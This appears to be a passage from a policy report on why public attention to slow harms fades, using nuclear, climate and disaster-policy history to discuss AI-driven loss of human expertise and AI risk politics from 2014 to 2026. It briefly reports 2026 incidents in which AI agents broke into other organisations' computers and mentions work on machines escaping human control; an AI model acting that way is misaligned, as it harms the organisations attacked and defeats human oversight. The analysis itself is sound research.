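The economist Anthony Downs offered the best-known account of how interest fades over years. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, wrote about domestic problems in the United States and wanted to know how long Americans would stay interested in the environment. He argued that public interest in a problem often follows a cycle of its own, which has little to do with whether the problem is getting better or worse. The cycle has five stages:

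1. In the pre-problem stage, conditions are already bad and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention. Conditions are often worse at this point than they are when the public finally notices.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm follow, often after dramatic events. People are frightened by the problem but also confident that society can solve it quickly.
3. People then realise the cost of significant progress. A solution would take a great deal of money, and large groups would have to give up something they value.
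4. Intense public interest gradually declines, often while a newer issue is entering its own second stage.
5. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals. The agencies and programmes that governments set up during the excitement usually survive.

In Downs's third stage, people see that some of the harm comes from arrangements that benefit many people. Cars, for example, cause smog and traffic jams but also let millions travel where they like. Downs argued that this leads to the fourth stage, in which some people become discouraged, others feel threatened by the subject and avoid thinking about it, and others get bored. Most people feel a mixture of the three.

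The same could happen with the ministry that lets an AI system decide benefit claims. Suppose newspapers report a series of wrongful refusals, and most voters want trained staff to check every decision. The ministry replies that it would have to hire 2,000 caseworkers and claimants would wait three weeks longer for their money. Many voters would still think the system unfair, but they would have less reason to read another article about it.

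Downs did not expect every problem to go through the cycle. He named three conditions that such problems usually meet to some degree:

- Most people suffer much less from the problem than some minority does. He thought that the minority was usually less than 15 per cent of the population, so most people's own lives did not keep reminding them.
- The suffering comes from arrangements that bring significant benefits to a majority or to a powerful minority.
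- The problem is not exciting in itself, or has stopped being so. A study guide by Simonpoli quotes his explanation that much of the public consumes news "as a form of entertainment", so a dull problem loses its audience to livelier ones.

Gradual disempowerment fits the second condition well, since AI saves money for employers and time for users. It also fits the third, because a ministry's slow loss of expertise is not dramatic enough for television. Whether it fits the first is less clear. Early harm, such as lost jobs, might fall on a minority, but the theory holds that nearly everyone would eventually lose influence. By Downs's reasoning, attention should last longer once the harm is that widespread, though by then it may be too late to reverse the harm.

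His article was an essay, and its account of people's motives is hard to test. If interest in a problem falls, someone can always say that people became bored, but the fall may be the only evidence of that. A detailed historical case offers a better check, because a historian can look for other reasons why interest fell.

### American concern about nuclear weapons after 1963

Americans had good reason to think about nuclear weapons in the 1950s. Fallout from hydrogen bomb tests reached Japanese fishermen in 1954, radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and radioactive strontium began to appear in wheat and milk in 1959. In May 1960, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) held a rally in New York that thousands of people attended. In September 1963, the Senate approved a treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground.

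*From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes how suddenly American attention to nuclear weapons faded in the 1960s. In 1959, 64 per cent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16 per cent did, and it soon disappeared from the list. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, disbanded after only 25 came in spring 1964. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons, and few novels or films about them appeared.

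The arms race continued even as attention faded. The treaty still allowed underground tests, and the United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, although the earlier period included a temporary halt to testing. The United States also developed missiles that could carry up to sixteen separately aimed warheads, and both superpowers continued to build more powerful weapons.

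Boyer finds that two popular explanations don't account for why the protests stopped when they did. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had argued that people numb themselves to a threat too terrible to think about, and other writers blamed the influence of the Pentagon and its suppliers. Both factors were already present in the 1950s, when people did protest. Similarly, human psychology and technology firms' lobbying budgets may explain why attention to slow AI problems is generally low, but not why it falls in a particular year.

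Boyer's own explanation combines several changes. The treaty and later arms talks gave an impression of progress, and relations with the Soviet Union did improve. He accepts that people had some reason to be less afraid, since the danger depends on how likely governments are to use their weapons as well as on how many they have. Nuclear tests moved underground, out of public view. Officials and magazines promoted nuclear power as a source of cheap energy and medical progress. According to deterrence theory, large arsenals would prevent a war, and the debate about the theory became so technical that few outsiders could follow it.

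The loss of a visible danger matters especially for slow problems. The treaty removed the nuclear contamination that people could find in their milk, but less visible nuclear dangers remained. A law that dealt with the most shocking conduct of AI companions might similarly reduce interest in people's wider dependence on AI. That would be no reason to oppose the law, but its supporters would need another way to keep attention on the wider problem.

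Some activists tried to make the danger of nuclear war vivid again. In 1970 two sociologists in Missouri showed students a documentary about the victims of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and found that it made them more opposed to nuclear war. Boyer doubts that the effect lasted, and the sociologists' test, given right after the film, could not show whether it did.

The Vietnam War took over much of the remaining attention. In a 1969 Gallup poll that asked for the two or three most important problems facing the country, 63 per cent of respondents mentioned Vietnam and 2 per cent mentioned the danger of nuclear war. Campaigners also turned to the war. When SANE's board met in July 1966, disarmament, nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons shared item 9 on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. Its executive director wrote that SANE would much rather work on disarmament,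 but he saw no real choice but to focus on the war until it ended. In 1969 SANE dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name.

Vietnam was only part of the reason younger activists left. Many had already lost patience with SANE, which preferred newspaper advertisements and famous supporters to mass protest. Students for a Democratic Society, a radical campus group, also assumed that the managers in Washington were rational enough to avoid nuclear war. When its organisers went to work in poor neighbourhoods, they found that residents cared far more about garbage collection than about the arms race.

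This case fits Downs's description of fading attention better than his explanation for it. Public interest collapsed while the problem remained largely unsolved, and the numbing Lifton described resembles the reaction of people who suppress thoughts of a threatening subject. But Boyer's account gives little sign that Americans worked out what they would have to sacrifice for disarmament and then gave up. Many seem to have thought the treaty had begun to solve the problem. An advocate who followed Downs would look for solutions that require less sacrifice, whereas Boyer's evidence suggests preparing for the months after a partial success.

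The polls also measured salience rather than fear, which may have lasted longer. When a power failure darkened the north-eastern United States in November 1965, many people assumed a nuclear war had begun. Officials kept working on nuclear arms control and negotiated treaties in 1968 and 1972, but the public pressure on them to agree to anything more ambitious had largely disappeared.

### Different lengths, lasting issues and revivals

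Downs allowed the stages to vary in length, and they vary so much that the cycle is little help in predicting how long attention will last. Public concern about nuclear weapons dropped within a year or two of the treaty, but the environmental scientist Donella Meadows estimated that the excitement after the first Earth Day, in 1970, lasted almost a decade. An advocate who knows that an issue has reached the second stage still doesn't know whether to plan for six months or ten years.

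Attention to some issues hardly fades. *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post that reprints much of Downs's article, notes that economic conditions are a constant concern in Gallup's polls while other issues come and go. This fits Downs's first condition, because prices and wages affect almost everyone. Attention to other issues settles at a new level. Holt and Barkemeyer (2012) found repeated cycles in media coverage of climate change, but coverage of sustainable development rose in steps and did not return to where it started.

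Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015) review Downs's article and later research on it in a handbook chapter. Critics have complained that Downs described too many stages, paid too little attention to links between issues, and overlooked how new institutions can sustain attention. The last two complaints are only partly fair. Downs wrote that part of an old problem may become attached to a newer one, and that new agencies often have some effect after the public has moved on. He concluded that problems which have been through the cycle almost always get more attention on average than those the public has never discovered. But he said little about how the new agencies work, which Peters and Hogwood later examined in the records of government organisations.

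Interest may also fall for a good reason. In political scientists' thermostatic model, people want less action as the government does more. Johnson and colleagues (2005) found some support for this in American states, where public concern fell when environmental policy came with a real improvement in water pollution. A drop in attention therefore doesn't by itself show that the public has neglected a problem. Researchers also have to measure the problem separately, as Boyer did when he looked at weapons and tests as well as polls. A loss of human influence is much harder to measure because it has no obvious unit.

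Attention can also return. According to Resources, an environmental policy magazine, the environment became a prominent national issue again in the early 1980s, when many Americans felt that two of President Reagan's appointees did not share their commitment to it. People had thought the issue was settled, and the appointments gave them reason to doubt it.

Public attention to nuclear weapons returned in the late 1970s. According to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, the end of the Vietnam War left peace groups free to work on the issue, and the Cold War became more tense. Contamination from nuclear power plants also revived fears that the promise of nuclear power had helped to calm a decade earlier. Older organisations recovered and new ones appeared, and by 1980 American peace groups were beginning to unite behind a proposal to freeze the arms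 race. By then the superpowers had been enlarging and refining their arsenals for more than fifteen years, with little public pressure to stop.

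## Why gradual harms are noticed late and acted on later

Concern about nuclear weapons could revive in the late 1970s partly because people already knew what the danger looked like. Many slow AI problems have not yet had a first surge of attention. John Kingdon, a political scientist who studied how subjects reach the US government's agenda, described two main ways officials notice a problem. One is through a change in an indicator, a statistic they monitor, such as the yearly number of road deaths. The other is through a focusing event, which is sudden and visible and draws the attention of the public and officials at the same time. Officials also learn from evaluations of existing programmes, but these are little help with a problem that has no programme yet.

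### What makes an event focus attention

Kingdon thought that indicators usually need a push from something more dramatic to draw attention. If the push comes when a proposal is ready and politicians are willing, it opens a policy window, a short period when action is possible. He counted even a policymaker's personal experience as a push, and Birkland (2018) argued that this concept was too broad.

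Birkland, in *After Disaster*, had used a narrower definition to compare earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, and that causes or reveals possible harm mainly to one place or community. The public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time, so officials have little time to agree on a reassuring account first. Birkland calls such events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract.

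The loss of expertise in the ministry that handed its benefit claims to an AI system doesn't meet nearly any part of this definition. Caseworkers retire one at a time, the effects spread across the whole country, and senior officials may know about the loss for years before any voter does. Security incidents, including those in 2026 in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, fit the definition much better.

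Even a disaster may mobilise hardly anyone. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events change which issues dominate their field, but that the response depends partly on which groups already work in that field. His lecture slides, hosted by MIT OpenCourseWare, compare earthquakes with hurricanes. He tried to explain how much attention each disaster received by its damage and deaths, its scope, the news coverage, the number of people who spoke up and their attitude to existing policy. This explanation worked better for earthquakes because there was more politics around them.

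Birkland also recorded what witnesses told Congress about earthquakes and hurricanes. When their testimony concerned a specific disaster of either kind, they talked mostly about relief. When it did not, earthquake witnesses talked mostly about the federal programme for reducing earthquake hazards, while hurricane witnesses still talked about relief. A likely reason is that earthquakes had a group of specialists with a policy to defend between disasters. Without such a group, a hurricane can destroy thousands of homes and lead to little demand for anything except compensation.

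An organised group does not guarantee policy action either. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) observe in *During Disaster* that school shootings get a great deal of attention but seldom change policy, because opposing sides give rival accounts of the problem. By contrast, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. New laws may also do little more than add money to existing programmes. A single event often has less effect on policy than several similar ones, because officials gain experience of the problem as events recur.

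To find out whether COVID-19 was a focusing event, DeLeo and colleagues compared it with earlier outbreaks by counting mentions of the diseases in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record* from 1995 to 2020. COVID-19 did not meet the definition, because experts had expected a pandemic and this one spread over months and reached every region. Yet it had a profound effect on what Congress and the press discussed. They conclude that there is no sharp line between sudden events and mounting numbers as routes onto the agenda. A rapid rise in cases, as with swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014, can draw attention to a problem much as an explosion would.

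A problem can attract attention without a single dramatic event if its indicator worsens fast enough. Slow problems usually have neither a dramatic event nor a fast-worsening indicator, but they can sometimes gain attention by being linked to an event, as climate change did in 1988.

### The summer of 1988

Scientists warned about global warming for years before most Americans took much notice. By the end of the 1970s, most climate scientists expected warming, probably evident around the year 2000, which then seemed remote. Spencer Weart writes in his history of the subject, published by the American Institute of Physics, that the public suspected it should be concerned but saw many more pressing problems. The Sierra Club had known about the issue since the early 1970s but gave it little attention. Unlike an oil spill, which visibly damaged a particular beach, warming did not seem like a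 "back yard" issue that would move people to act.

The summer of 1988 brought extraordinary heat and drought. Ungar (1992), in *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*, argues that the weather created a social scare, which made audiences receptive to claims scientists had already been making. He builds on Hilgartner and Bosk's account of public arenas, adding that the audience's mood matters as well as the skill of those making the claim. He concludes that environmental warnings succeed most often when they are tied to dramatic real-world events.

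Meadows described the scramble in a newspaper column at the time. Reporters constantly called climatologists and quoted them on front pages, and Congress asked them to testify. The scientists were thrilled to have an audience of millions but wary, because they had been through flurries of press interest before. They risked losing people who had come to hear about the drought if they gave only careful answers about long-term averages, but they would be claiming more than they knew if they called it a sign of global warming.

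People soon became less receptive to claims about warming as concern about the drought faded, according to Ungar, and the issue lost some of its standing as a "celebrity" problem. But the decline was only relative. Two United Nations bodies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change later in 1988, and governments agreed on a climate convention in 1992. The hot summer brought forward a discussion that scientists had prepared for, and some of the official work continued after the public lost interest.

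Ungar thought that social scares might also matter for future problems involving new technologies. Suppose the ministry's AI system fails for two weeks and the remaining caseworkers cannot keep up with the claims. Campaigners could use the failure to talk about lost expertise, and their case would be stronger than the climatologists' because the backlog would be direct evidence of the loss. But the ministry could choose a simpler remedy and buy a second AI system as a backup, which would prevent another backlog but leave its staff just as unable to question a decision.

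### A number for dependence on AI

By 1988, climate scientists had thirty years of continuous readings of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and people could agree on what the readings meant even if they disagreed about the consequences. There is no agreed measure of dependence on AI, and the ministry's case shows why one is hard to choose.

The easiest number to collect is the share of decisions that the AI system drafts, but this only measures use. A ministry could draft every letter with AI and still have staff who can do the work without it. A better measure might be how often caseworkers change a draft, though a fall in that number could be good or bad. If they change 120 of every 1,000 drafts in the first year and 30 in the fourth, the system may have become four times as accurate, or the caseworkers may have stopped noticing errors.

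To tell these apart, the ministry could test its staff. Each year it could slip 100 drafts with known errors into the ordinary workload, count how many the caseworkers caught, and withdraw them all before they reached a claimant. A fall from 85 to 50 over four years would be fairly clear evidence that people were losing the ability to correct the system. The ministry could also have caseworkers decide a sample of claims without the AI.

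Such tests are feasible, but officials and researchers might not settle on one for several reasons. A ministry that never tested its staff before it introduced AI has no starting point for comparison. The test takes staff time this year, and a bad result would embarrass whoever ordered it. People can also disagree about what a bad result means. Few people regret losing mental arithmetic now that everyone has a calculator, and a minister might say the same of a caseworker's skill if the system rarely makes mistakes. Whether catching 50 errors out of 100 is too few depends on how much one values people's ability to overrule the system, which no test can settle. Even an agreed figure for benefits would not apply to courts or schools, where the skills differ, so there would be no single curve to show a newspaper.

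### Why voters give little credit for prevention

The minister might still put off acting even if the tests exist, she believes their poor results and no company lobbies against a new rule. American spending on natural disasters offers some of the best evidence on why, because researchers can compare spending before a disaster with spending after it.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined county records of federal spending and disaster damage with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief spending included payments to farmers for lost crops and grants for clearing debris. Preparedness spending included flood control, training and planning for hurricanes. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness, in 2008 prices.

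They then asked whether the president's party gained votes in counties that received more relief or preparedness spending. They controlled for lasting differences between counties, national swings in each election and the party's previous vote in the county. The previous vote matters because administrations sent more relief to counties that had supported them. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party. They estimated that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no significant effect on the vote.

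Healy and Malhotra also estimated what preparedness was worth. In their model, a 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 per cent. They turned this into dollars as follows:

- Average damage was $47.0 billion per cycle, so 0.105 per cent of it is about $49.4 million.
- Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so 1 per cent of it is $6.7 million.
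- Dividing the first by the second gives a saving of about $7.37 for each dollar spent.

That saving covers a single cycle. Healy and Malhotra assumed it would recur in later cycles but shrink by about a third each time, because flood defences wear out and money today is worth more than money later. Applying that reduction from the first cycle onwards gives a total of about $15.

The $15 figure is the average return on past projects. The next dollar would probably save less, because governments are likely to fund the most urgent projects first. The estimate is also imprecise. The standard error is compatible with a saving of about $1.60 to $13 in one cycle. Even near the bottom of that range, preparedness saved more than it cost, yet voters gave no detectable reward for it.

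The delay between preparedness spending and its benefits does not seem to explain why voters fail to reward it. Healy and Malhotra examined projects that began and ended within one presidential term, and voters did not reward those either. Larger projects did no better than small ones. Voters also did not seem to care only about the final year before the election, since relief in that year had about the same effect as relief over three years.

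Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals but did not significantly reward relief spent on shared purposes such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending went to shared purposes, and the 0.4 per cent that went to individuals was too little to show whether voters would reward direct preparedness payments. Voters may also have ignored preparedness spending because they never heard of it, but Healy and Malhotra could not test this because they had no measure of news coverage.

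A disaster can make preparedness popular for a while. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, 64 per cent of California voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control. Experts had already called the state's levees a ticking time bomb. In New Orleans, 30 per cent of residents in late 2006 named levees and flood protection among the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters named them as the top concern. The change from two choices to one may explain part of that drop, but the drop is probably too large for it to explain all of it. Hurricane Betsy, which struck New Orleans in 1965, had also led to a federal project to improve the levees, due for completion in 1978. The government postponed the date to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was unfinished when Katrina hit.

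Later research is somewhat more favourable to voters. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes survey research suggesting that opposition comes less from lack of experience with disasters than from lack of information about what preparedness can achieve. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators underestimate public interest in preparedness. These findings are compatible with the election results, because people can favour flood defences in a poll and still vote on other matters, just as they can worry about AI without naming it as the country's most important problem.

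The election results are discouraging for the minister with an AI law. If she pays to keep trained caseworkers, she prevents wrongful refusals, but no claimant will know that he would have been wrongly refused. If she does nothing and the refusals happen, her government can compensate the victims, who will notice. She might improve her chances by including in the law something individuals can use at once, such as a right to have a trained person reconsider any refusal. Healy and Malhotra's data cannot show whether this would win votes, but the results of one American programme are slightly encouraging. In the late 1990s, Project Impact gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare for disasters together with local businesses and leaders. Compared with the previous election, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 per cent better in those communities than elsewhere. Healy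 and Malhotra acknowledge that other differences between the communities could explain this.

### Whether citizens are impatient or distrustful

Voters might undervalue a later benefit because they prefer to have things sooner, or because they doubt the benefit will ever come. These explanations lead to different advice, since a government can reduce doubt but can do little about impatience.

Jacobs and Matthews concluded in *Why do citizens discount the future?* (2012) that Americans give less weight to delayed benefits and that uncertainty explains much of this. They describe the experiment in detail in an earlier conference version, *Does Timing Matter?* (2008). In February 2008, 1,067 American adults read a short briefing about Social Security, the public pension system. It described a reform that would slightly raise taxes and cut pensions immediately to avoid much larger tax rises and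 cuts later. Each respondent read a randomly assigned version in which the larger cuts would otherwise come in 5, 10 or 40 years, and then rated the reform.

A majority of respondents opposed the reform on each of three questions. Support was about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 when the benefit was 5 years away than when it was 40 years away. This is a moderate effect, about as large as the gap in support between people ten years apart in age. The difference in support between benefits 10 and 40 years away was too small to distinguish from chance. Every version stated the benefits several times, so a failure to point out the distant ones cannot alone explain the lower support.

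To separate impatience from doubt, Jacobs and Matthews compared people who did and did not trust the government. Trust measured on a general political scale made no difference. They found a clearer result only when they used a single question about whether the government wastes taxpayers' money and asked respondents whether they would be willing to pay the reform's costs. Among people who thought the government wasted a lot, moving the benefit from 5 to 40 years away changed willingness to pay by 18.4 points out of 100. Among those with more trust, the delay had no detectable effect. This was the largest contrast, and it comes from respondents who had read no assurance that the reform would work.

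The pattern makes sense, because someone who expects politicians to spend the savings on something else has good reason to prefer an earlier benefit. But it appeared only after Jacobs and Matthews had tried several measures of trust and more than one question about the reform, which increases the chance of a fluke. A later experiment found that political trust did not affect how people weighed the delay. Distrust is a plausible part of the explanation, perhaps a large one, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that delay reduces support.

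Some respondents read that experts agreed the plan would succeed and that similar plans had worked before, but this raised their confidence in it by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A minister who quotes experts to answer doubts about her AI law will therefore probably not reassure people much. Jacobs and Matthews later argued in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (2017) that support for costly public investment depends on whether the institutions involved make delivery credible. The minister might do better to put the money for caseworkers in a fund that her successors cannot easily spend on other things, or to publish the number of trained staff every year so that voters can check progress.

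The two bodies of research seem to disagree about whether speed helps because they cover different moments. Jacobs and Matthews found more support for a benefit that comes sooner, while Healy and Malhotra found that voters did not reward even preparedness projects that finished within a term. Respondents in the pension experiment had just read about the benefit several times, whereas most voters in a county may never have heard that someone strengthened the levee. The minister needs people to believe in the benefit when she proposes the law and to remember it at the election.

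### The case for waiting

Postponement is sometimes the right decision. Suppose the minister acts at once and requires a caseworker to sign every decision that the AI system drafts. If each caseworker has to sign 200 a day, most will sign without reading. The rule would add cost and delay, and give claimants the false impression that somebody had checked. Two years later, the ministry might learn that closely reviewing one claim in twenty, chosen at random, catches more errors. By then the signature rule would have its own staff and procedures, and repealing it would take another law.

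Attention spent on AI could also go to other problems. A committee with six free hearing days can use one for caseworkers' skills or for hospital waiting lists, where the patients are already ill. Healy and Malhotra, who do not claim that governments neglect every kind of prevention, suggest that voters may have encouraged excessive attention to airline security after the attacks of September 2001 because it was so visible. An advocate who makes a problem more prominent can push a government to do more about it than is worthwhile.

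The best-known argument on the other side is the Collingridge dilemma, from David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people could change it easily, but they do not yet know which effects will be harmful. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Waiting to regulate a technology is safer when the harmful part can be fixed later. Governments made seat belts compulsory decades after cars became common. The delay led to many deaths, but it did not make the rule much harder to introduce, because manufacturers could add belts without redesigning the car. Cities built around driving are harder to change. Their shops and homes are now too far apart for many people to walk, and no rule can quickly move them closer together.

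A small calculation makes the choice clearer. Suppose it would cost 10 million to keep enough trained caseworkers for the next few years, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the ministry will turn out to need them. If it lets them go and then needs them, it has to rebuild the skill. Ignoring any harm to claimants in the meantime, acting now is cheaper when

cost now < probability of need × cost later

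If rebuilding would cost 15 million, the expected cost of waiting is 7.5 million, and the ministry should wait. If rebuilding would cost 40 million because nobody is left to train new staff, the expected cost is 20 million, and the ministry should act. If the skill can never be recovered, the cost of waiting may have no sensible upper limit. Much of the disagreement about early AI rules is about how much rebuilding would cost, or whether it would be possible at all.

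The calculation also assumes that the ministry will learn something by waiting. Collingridge's dilemma describes harms that eventually become obvious, but a gradual loss of skill may never become obvious unless someone looks for it. After waiting four years, the ministry will know much more if it has tested its staff every year. Otherwise, it will be just as uncertain and have fewer caseworkers. The case for waiting is therefore weak if nobody is trying to find out more, and strongest if the government pays for measurement and keeps the means to change course.

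Early action can be simple and easy to reverse. The ministry could, at modest cost, keep one regional office where staff decide claims without AI, and close it later if the worry proved groundless. A rule that expires after three years unless legislators renew it is also easier to correct than a permanent one.

### When the long term falls within one term of office

Fast progress in AI may weaken the argument about short-sighted politicians, which assumes that the costs of acting fall before the next election and the benefits after it. If AI systems improve so quickly that a ministry loses its expertise in three years instead of fifteen, the minister who ignores the problem may still be in office when claimants begin to suffer. It would then be in the minister's interest to support the AI law. Officials would also be more likely to notice the problem, since DeLeo and colleagues found that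 rapidly worsening numbers can attract attention without a disaster.

This is partly right, but it helps less than it seems to. The shortest delay in the pension experiment was five years, so Jacobs and Matthews did not test benefits that arrive within a single term. The disaster data do cover that case, and voters gave no credit for preparedness that began and ended within one term. A minister might come to fear blame for a failure while she is in office, but the disaster study is less informative about that motive than about hope of reward.

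The harm may also become permanent before anyone sees it. For example, experienced caseworkers might leave within two years of a new AI system's arrival, but the first serious failure might not come until the sixth year. The minister could then act easily during her own term, but the public would not become angry until her successor's. Faster AI progress would shorten both delays, but it would give her no more reason to act unless the failure came before the election.

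Legislation does not speed up when problems develop faster. If a law takes two years to draft and pass and another year to put into effect, lawmakers have time to fail once and try again on a problem that develops over fifteen years, but not on one that develops over three. Rapid change also makes a rule written for today's systems more likely to be out of date when it takes effect, which strengthens the case for waiting even as rapid change makes waiting more harmful. This favours measures that depend little on the details of any one system, such as testing whether staff can still do their work without it.

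## Attention to AI risk from 2014 to 2026

Interest in the risks of AI has already surged, faded and returned, so the theories of attention can be compared with what happened. This record is harder to interpret than a graph of page views because attention to AI is not always attention to its risks. A parliament can discuss AI more every year while discussing its dangers less, and a poll question about "AI and data centres" may reflect anger over electricity bills.

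### A small circle of experts

Between 2014 and 2017, the people who worried about advanced AI were mostly researchers, philosophers and a few wealthy donors. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how machines much smarter than people might escape human control. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute released an open letter in favour of research to make AI safe and beneficial. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk signed it, which helped it get newspaper coverage. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli report on the 2026 American elections, says that investors and safety researchers held the earlier debate at private cocktail parties in San Francisco.

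Governments showed little interest in AI risk. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) reviewed the documents of the G7, a group of large democracies, and found that the term "artificial intelligence" appeared in a 1982 address by the French president François Mitterrand and then practically vanished until 2016. G7 statements over the next few years were mostly about AI's economic benefits, with some mention of safety, bias and misuse.

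This looks like Downs's pre-problem stage, except that the experts of 2014 were mostly warning about conditions that did not exist yet, so doubters could wait and see. Attention had no sharp peak in those years, but they left behind organisations and researchers who were ready when a larger audience arrived, much as climate scientists were in 1988.

### ChatGPT and the letters of 2023

AI risk reached a larger audience after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. Within four months, 58 per cent of American adults had heard of ChatGPT, according to a Pew poll that Kraus cites. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model. About a week later the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter. Its signatories wanted every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none of the leading companies paused. On 30 May the Center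 for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

The public and officials discovered ChatGPT at almost the same time, as happens with what Birkland calls focusing events, but it was not one because it did no sudden harm to any one place. The letters came after the surge in attention had begun, and their main message was a reminder of a worry that was at least eight years old. They probably succeeded in large part because their audience had just tried the technology.

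Governments acted quickly in 2023. The G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, which included tests for biological threats and for models that could copy themselves. Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety and put £100 million into a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. The United States set up a similar institute in November.

The peak lasted longer in some arenas than in others. In France it was over by late 2023, when the government joined Germany and Italy in opposing rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, although it had earlier proposed that the Act cover them. In the G7, leaders and ministers were still discussing risks alongside benefits in 2024. In December 2024, Leicht (2024) judged in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the policy window opened by ChatGPT had been too small for what advocates tried to achieve.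 By that account, the window lasted about two years.

### The turn to competitiveness

In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Leicht thought the fight over the bill had left its opponents organised and ready for the next fight. He also thought advocates had chosen a poor moment, because they wanted rules for capabilities that did not exist yet. In his view, the bill would have given companies paperwork immediately without noticeably improving anyone's life. He would have put more effort into government institutes that build expertise and face less resistance. He admitted that his argument is weaker if the risks arrive abruptly, without smaller warnings first.

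Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. At a summit in Paris the next month, Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States also removed "safety" from its institute's name. The G7 leaders' statement on AI in June did not contain the word. Congress considered a ban on most state AI laws, but the Senate rejected a ten-year version by 99 votes to 1.

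Kraus attributes much of this turn to the new administration, but not all of it, because France changed its position a year before Trump won. France had a promising AI company, Mistral, whose co-founder, a former minister, warned that the cost of complying with the AI Act "could kill Mistral". Rivalry with China, lobbying and the growing profits of AI companies also contributed.

This partly fits Downs's account, since governments had started to weigh the downsides of acting, which is his third stage. But boredom does not seem to have played much of a role, because politicians kept talking about AI. Instead, the definition of the problem changed. In 2023 many leaders asked how to keep AI safe, and by 2025 more of them asked how to avoid falling behind. Hilgartner and Bosk's account of rival definitions fits this change better than Downs's cycle does.

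Public worry about AI grew while officials turned away from the danger. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a poll from December 2025, 63 per cent of American voters were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years earlier.

### Speeches and company reports kept rising

A simple count of AI mentions in parliamentary debates can be misleading. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected just over 1.5 million speeches by members of 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for words connected with AI and automation in each country's languages and found 19,411 speeches. They then used a language model to pick out the ones about work. The model agreed with a human coder on 97.8 per cent of the 538 speeches both classified.

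Speeches containing the search terms rose from 1.06 per cent of debate in 2023 to 1.70 per cent in early 2026. Over the same period, the share of those speeches that were about work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 per cent. Speeches about work therefore grew from about 0.19 to 0.57 per cent of debate, which accounts for about 60 per cent of the overall increase.

| Share of all speeches | 2023 | January to April 2026 |
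|---|---|---|
| AI and work | 0.19% | 0.57% |
| AI and anything else | 0.87% | 1.13% |
| All AI speeches | 1.06% | 1.70% |

Speeches on AI and work tripled as a share of debate and account for about 60 per cent of the total increase. The series begins after ChatGPT appeared, so it misses the first jump, and it ends before the incidents of summer 2026. Comparing the first and last years could also hide a dip in between. Even so, the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that parliaments lost interest in AI after 2023.

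The rising number of speeches includes many in favour of faster AI adoption, so it is a poor measure of support for caution. When speakers on AI and work proposed a response, 55.2 per cent of the proposals were to invest in AI or encourage its use. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8 per cent, training 20.6 per cent, and compensation for people who lose out 2.3 per cent.

Views of AI differed sharply by party. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view described AI as a threat to workers, while parties of the right mentioned opportunities in 80 to 86 per cent of theirs. Governing parties were more hopeful than opposition parties, even after Chueri and Törnberg allowed for ideology. Advocates' allies might therefore become less receptive to warnings about AI after winning an election, although the study did not follow individual parties into office.

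Boards of directors also paid more attention during the years of competitiveness. The share of British companies' annual reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8 per cent in 2020 to 41.2 per cent in 2025, with the largest rise in 2024, the year of the California veto. But much of this attention was shallow. *The AI Risk Observatory* counts a risk disclosure as substantive if it explains how the harm would come about and names concrete controls, systems or targets. Only 4.3 per cent of the 2025 reports met that standard. The paper's example of boilerplate is a statement that AI is evolving rapidly and may affect the business.

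### The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025

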